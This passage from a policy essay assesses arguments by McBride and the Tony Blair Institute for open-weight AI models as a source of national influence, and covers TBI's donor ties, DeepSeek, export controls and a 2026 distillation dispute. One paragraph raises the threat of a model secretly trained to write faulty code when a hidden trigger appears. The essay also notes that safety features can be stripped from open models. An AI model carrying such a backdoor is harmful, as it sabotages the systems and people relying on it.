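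McBride and his co-authors acknowledge much of this. They list limited auditability and hidden security flaws among the risks of foreign models, and recommend domestic computing capacity as a fallback. But Turobov thinks a state must control its data and infrastructure before it can negotiate as an equal, while McBride and his co-authors think good contracts, several suppliers and some domestic capacity will usually be enough.

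Turobov's own remedy is to reserve a growing share of public AI contracts, outside defence, for British-owned companies based in Britain. But a British company can also keep its model secret, and may well run it on an American cloud. To inspect a system, officials need a legal or contractual right to do so and the skills to use that right. Local ownership helps more if a foreign government decides to cut off access. Models that a government can download and run itself also help in that case, and the Tony Blair Institute published another paper on them in February 2026.

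The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. The Cambridge brief also rejects self-sufficiency, though it calls for the government to be a reliable first customer for British AI companies. It cites Tract, which closed after two years because its founders found the British market too small and resistant to change. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) likewise recommends building national strengths and alliances that give Britain leverage.

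### Criticism of the Tony Blair Institute

TBI's critics doubt that it can give neutral advice about buying technology. Geoghegan and Bulman (2025) reported in *Inside the Tony Blair Institute* that the foundation of Larry Ellison, founder of the software company Oracle, had given or pledged TBI at least £257 million since 2021. Oracle has earned £1.1 billion from the British public sector since the start of 2022.

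The investigation drew on interviews with 29 current and former TBI staff, most of them anonymous. Some said the money had turned the institute into a promoter of AI and, in effect, a lobbyist for Oracle. Two recalled that sections about risks had started disappearing from their draft reports. In Kenya, which the report treats as a model of good bargaining, former staff complained that their work had shrunk to pushing Oracle's technology. One said officials there joked about "Uncle Larry" because they heard the pitch so often.

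TBI denied promoting the commercial interests of Oracle or any other technology company. It said that it was separate from Oracle, that the two worked together to help some of the world's poorest countries, and that governments alone chose their suppliers. Its chief policy strategist, Benedict Macon-Cooney, said that there was no conflict of interest and that donations were ringfenced. Geoghegan and Bulman do not mention McBride, who joined TBI only in 2025.

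In December 2025 Britain's lobbying regulator cleared TBI of unregistered consultant lobbying in the matter it had investigated. The question was narrow, because the law covers contact with ministers and the most senior officials on behalf of a paying client, and TBI gave assurances that nobody had paid it for such contact (Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists, *Summary of investigation*, 2025). A donor can influence a think tank's ideas without being a client in this sense.

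TBI's access to government has continued. In February 2026 the Treasury put it on a panel with IBM and the British company Faculty AI, to advise on spreading successful uses of AI across government and on where to invest. *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use* (Dunton, 2026) reported that Laura Gilbert, TBI's senior director of AI, was understood to have attended the first meeting. Gilbert joined TBI after four months at the Ellison Institute of Technology, according to Democracy for Sale's *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir*. James Murray, the minister in charge, said that the panel would give the government "hard truths". But two of its three named organisations sell technology services and the third receives money from a technology billionaire, so the panel may not be well placed to advise a department to use less AI.

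There are also doubts about TBI's figures. In *Code Dependency*, Shearer and Davies (2026) recall that its 2024 estimate that AI could save the British public sector £40 billion was ridiculed. TBI's researchers had used ChatGPT to help judge which public-sector tasks AI could do. McBride did not co-write the study, but Iosad, who later wrote with him about sovereignty, did.

The sovereignty report thanks employees of Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for their advice, and its first recommendation is to secure access to the kind of models these companies sell. Yet it also warns against companies that offer "sovereignty as a service" while making customers more dependent. It recommends that public contracts guarantee a government can take its data and models elsewhere, which a dominant supplier would be unlikely to ask for. In the foreword, Blair calls failure to get and use the best AI one of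 the greatest threats to sovereignty. This is the claim that most needs independent evidence, because it is very convenient for the companies that sell the best AI and the report does little to prove it.

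## The case for open AI models as a source of national influence

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it answers a question. A hospital with suitable computers can run a copy on site, so no patient records go to the developer. It can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on its own data. With a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, the developer keeps the weights and customers send in their questions over the internet.

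McBride and TBI usually call open-weight models "open-source AI", a common but loose term. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* gives a stricter definition, which requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share an AI system. Studying a system properly requires information about its training data and code, which many developers keep secret even when they publish the weights. Writers in Lawfare therefore call "open-source AI" a misnomer for models such as Meta's Llama. Weights alone are more like a finished program than its source code. The distinction matters because McBride's argument depends on a comparison with open-source software.

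### The argument of 2024

McBride made his case in two essays for the online journal Just Security: *Open Source AI* (June 2024) and *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (November 2024). His author page there lists both, though he may have had co-authors.

Much of the digital world runs on free software such as Linux and Python, and McBride expects AI to go the same way. Training a leading model is so expensive that most people will find it cheaper to build on somebody else's, and he thinks open models are the only opportunity many countries have to take part. That is a little too strong, since a country that cannot train a model can still pay to use a closed one, although it cannot examine that model's inner workings or keep a copy.

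He argues that whichever country supplies these models will gain influence over the infrastructure that others build on them, and that China intends to be that country. Western governments are partly to blame, because they resisted Chinese undersea cables, restricted sales of advanced chips and shut Huawei out of their markets. China responded by investing in technology that no American company could withhold. Chinese developers now work on open operating systems and RISC-V, an open chip design, as well as AI.

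McBride uses the history of the internet to explain why China's government, despite its attachment to censorship, would give away AI models. In 1997 President Clinton expected greater openness to make it harder for China's rulers to resist change, but they adopted the internet, controlled it and became stronger.

If all this is right, Western restrictions on open models would leave the world with Chinese ones, and McBride fears that "techno-authoritarian" values would come with them. He therefore wants Western governments to support open release by buying more open-source systems, funding their development, and making international agreements to cooperate on them. He proposes all three in one sentence of the June essay, without giving a budget or explaining which models would be too dangerous to publish.

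### Llama and the Chinese army

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, had used one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the case showed the need for the ENFORCE Act, a bill that could have effectively stopped American developers from releasing open-weight models.

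McBride replied to this reaction in his second essay. The model dated from early 2023, which he called "ancient by AI standards", and China already had models as good as American ones or better. The abilities of closed models leaked too, because a company can train its own model on the answers of a rival's, a method called distillation. Alibaba's Qwen sometimes identified itself as Claude, the closed model made by the American company Anthropic. He added that keeping American AI out of Chinese hands would soon require keeping it from everyone else as well.

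The point about the old model is convincing for that case, but it holds only as long as China has something just as good. If an American company published a model far ahead of anything in China, the Chinese army would gain a great deal from it.

This argument also does not address misuse by anyone other than China, such as criminal groups. McBride acknowledged that people can remove an open model's safety features and that the developer cannot see what they do with it afterwards. He called this a real trade-off, then turned to the benefits of openness and the competition with China. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* (2025) distinguishes China, which may already have powerful closed models, from smaller groups, which may depend more on open ones.

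That article also opposes export controls on open models, but proposes that developers assess the risks of each model before release, with independent oversight. Only vetted researchers would get a model that could help design a biological weapon. McBride could accept this without giving up much of his argument, because a foreign government that wants to translate documents or answer questions about pensions doesn't need such a model.

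McBride could reply that American caution is useless if a Chinese company publishes a dangerous model anyway. That would be true once such a model existed, but the risk is at least as good a reason to negotiate limits with China as to publish American models faster.

### How much influence a free model brings

The claim that suppliers gain influence is the weakest part of the argument. A Finnish student started Linux, but that did not make Finland a great power. American companies have profited greatly from Linux, mainly by selling services that run on it. McBride may be right to call openly released software a cornerstone of American technological dominance, but most of the power belongs to the companies that own what surrounds it.

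Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, raised a related objection when he and McBride appeared on a Just Security podcast in early 2025. He doubted that models were "sticky". If Meta published a better model than the Chinese company DeepSeek's, he said, researchers and companies would quickly switch to it. He worried more about data centres, electricity supply and 5G networks, which a country can't replace quickly.

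McBride agreed that infrastructure mattered. In the discussion, he also asked which was scarier, that China had made DeepSeek's model or that academics and whole countries had dropped everything and "ran straight to it". His own remark supports Heim's objection, because people who change models that readily can change back.

The claim about values has a similar problem. Heim pointed out that most of DeepSeek's censorship seemed to happen in its own online service, so users can avoid it by downloading the model, and can retrain the model to remove the rest. He was more concerned that a developer could train a model to behave normally until a secret trigger made it write faulty code. Such a model would be very hard to detect. That is a good reason to keep an untrusted model out of a power station, but the danger is sabotage rather than the spread of values. McBride's essays give no example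 of a country that became more authoritarian because its software ran on a Chinese model.

### DeepSeek and a mistaken forecast

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost far less to use. American commentators compared the shock to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. McBride said the release was "definitely not a Sputnik moment" and that it reaffirmed American dominance. He expected Chinese companies to keep making good models, but thought they would "absolutely" struggle to spread them around the world under stricter export controls on chips.

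In the months before February 2026, Chinese models made up about 50–60% of new open-model adoption, compared with about 25–30% for American ones, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026). By March, developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of the Chinese model Qwen, as Luong (2026) reported in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China.

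McBride, though an advocate of open models, wrongly assumed that China would need enough chips to serve the world. Open weights remove much of that need because hosting companies in other countries can run a Chinese model on their own machines, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains.

His argument about America's allies was stronger. The Biden administration's last rules on chip exports had put several NATO members in a second tier of countries with limited access. McBride thought the rules were an improvement in many ways, but said Eastern Europeans had taken them as a sign that they couldn't trust the United States and should look to open models, the best of which were Chinese. He also said open source would not solve every problem, and expected the world to use a mix of open and closed models.

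American policy soon moved towards his position. The Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025 treated open models as a strategic asset that could spread American technology abroad. McBride discussed the change that August on the podcast *Scaling Laws* with Nathan Lambert, who worked on training open models at the Allen Institute for AI.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

The American consensus lasted about a year. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that even sceptics thought roughly equal to the best public models from earlier that year. Six days later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had built it through huge-scale distillation of Anthropic's closed model Fable, using export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions, according to Truth on the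 Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds*.

If Kratsios was right, McBride had a point in 2024 when he said that secrecy doesn't stop copying. But a company can at least make a closed model harder to copy. By October, Anthropic had introduced defences that it said cut the amount of reasoning copiers could extract by 90–99% (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Developers can't protect a published model this way, because they lose control of the weights once they release them (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

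Another episode that summer supports McBride's argument more strongly. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control order against two closed American models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and both went offline worldwide for 18 days. No government can switch off a model that a customer has already downloaded. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the episode helped Chinese developers of open models and showed foreign customers that Washington had a "kill switch".

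Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, raises an economic objection that McBride's 2024 essays do not address. He thinks open weights discourage investment in better models, because a company that spends billions on training will find it harder to earn the money back if a free model nearly as good appears a few months later. This may be the best argument against open release from the American point of view, since the United States wants to keep its lead in AI as well as gain influence.

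Ball's employer, OpenAI, sells closed models, so it would benefit from restrictions on open ones. Companies on the other side have interests too. On 24 July Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which makes the same comparison with open-source software as McBride. James (2026) noted in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the signatories sells a closed frontier model. Nvidia sells chips, and free models give more people a reason to buy them.

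As of 15 October 2026, the government had neither banned Chinese open models from the American market nor put their makers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. Congress was considering narrower measures, according to Zhou. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would stop the Pentagon from using models from ten named Chinese companies, among others, including versions modified by others. In November, the administration issued rules restricting remote access to advanced American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

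American developers can still publish their weights. The administration has reportedly exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary safety review of new frontier models (Hess 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). This is close to what McBride wanted in 2024, though the exemption makes the unanswered question of misuse more pressing.

McBride seems to have said little in public about the dispute. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, from 2026, similarly argues that restricting American open models would send the world's developers to Chinese ones. But it was not among the articles on his author page in August, and there is no good reason to attribute it to him. The article also concedes that downloads are not the same as products, revenue or use by businesses, a caution that applies to all the adoption figures.

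The dispute has also cast doubt on his assumption that China will keep releasing open models. When Heim asked in 2025 whether the Communist Party would keep letting companies publish their models, McBride said he couldn't see it changing course, because China had committed itself to open source throughout its technology industry. In July 2026 Lawfare mentioned reports that Beijing was considering export controls on new open-weight models. If Beijing introduces them, the United States will face less Chinese competition in open models, and countries that rely on Chinese models will have to find alternatives.

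### The view from the middle powers

The Tony Blair Institute's February 2026 paper covers the same competition from the point of view of middle powers. McBride's essays were about how the United States and its allies could gain influence by supplying open models, whereas the institute wants middle powers to use those models without falling under that influence. Its press release names Guy Ward-Jackson as lead author and doesn't mention McBride, so the paper is best read as the institute's position, not McBride's, although it cites the report on government resilience that McBride helped write.

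The institute argues that adopting open models does not by itself end a country's dependence, for two reasons. A model may come with the cloud service, chips and technical standards that suit it best. Huawei, for example, has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa. Companies and public agencies may also build so many applications around one family of models that switching to another becomes expensive.

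This account explains how a supplier could gain influence better than McBride's essays do, and it partly answers Heim, because the cloud contract isn't easy to replace even if the model is. But it also means that the influence belongs mostly to whoever sells the cloud service, and that the free model is a way to attract customers.

In Ukraine's case, the supplier may get little in return. Oleksandr Bornyakov, the country's acting digital minister, wrote in the paper's foreword that Ukraine was building its national language model on Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, because "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer". If he is right, Google has given Ukraine a useful model and has little control over what happens to it. This benefits Ukraine but counts against the theory that supplying open models brings power over their users, though the United States may gain some goodwill.

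The institute therefore advises middle powers to put their effort into what surrounds the models:

1. Set up a national or regional programme to adapt existing open models. A national model trained from scratch would fall behind within months.
2. Pay for the upkeep of open software. In 2021 a flaw in Log4j, a small free program for recording what other software does, exposed governments and banks around the world. Germany already has a public agency that funds neglected programs of this kind.
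3. Assemble good data in one or two important fields. Britain's OpenBind project aims to produce more than 500,000 structures of proteins bound to other molecules, for use in drug discovery.
4. Use government purchasing to encourage open standards, but without quotas, which tend not to work.
5. Develop shared benchmarks, or standard tests, for uses such as cancer diagnosis. Countries that agree on the tests can then buy together and bargain for better terms.

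The advice about data concerns open government data, the subject of McBride's doctorate. The institute tells governments to start mostly with data that somebody wants.

But much of the paper's economic evidence concerns software. It cites an estimate that average GDP would be 2.2% lower in the long run if no country contributed to open-source software. This doesn't show what a country would gain from open AI models. The institute admits that comparing models to software is imperfect for security, since engineers can read code line by line but can't read a model that way. It also grants that open models still perform worse than closed ones, and that a department without technical staff may find it cheaper to buy a finished product.

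The strategy is also vulnerable because it relies on other countries continuing to publish good models. The institute says its case holds even if closed models pull further ahead, and tools and data would keep much of their value. But if Beijing restricted exports and American companies stopped releasing weights, a middle power would be left adapting old models, which would go out of date as quickly as the national models the institute advises against.

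### A British open-source lab

In *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT*, a March 2026 commentary, the institute applied this advice to Britain by proposing a UK Open-Source AI Lab. The lab would adapt open models for fields such as health and science, build tools for government departments to share, prepare valuable data and maintain important free software. It would grow out of the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), the government's in-house team of developers, and report to the AI minister or the prime minister's chief AI officer. The institute called for long-term funding but didn't specify an amount.

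i.AI's record is encouraging only in part. One of its early tools, Redbox, was meant for complicated document analysis, but most of the demand turned out to be for secure access to an ordinary language model. i.AI retired it as commercial products improved. The institute concludes that public developers should check what users need and be willing to stop, which is good advice. But a larger lab would face the same competition from companies, and a minister who had announced it as a world leader might find it harder to close a project.

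The government's efforts have so far been more modest. In June 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced funding to give open-source developers access to computing power, according to *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* (Saran, 2026).
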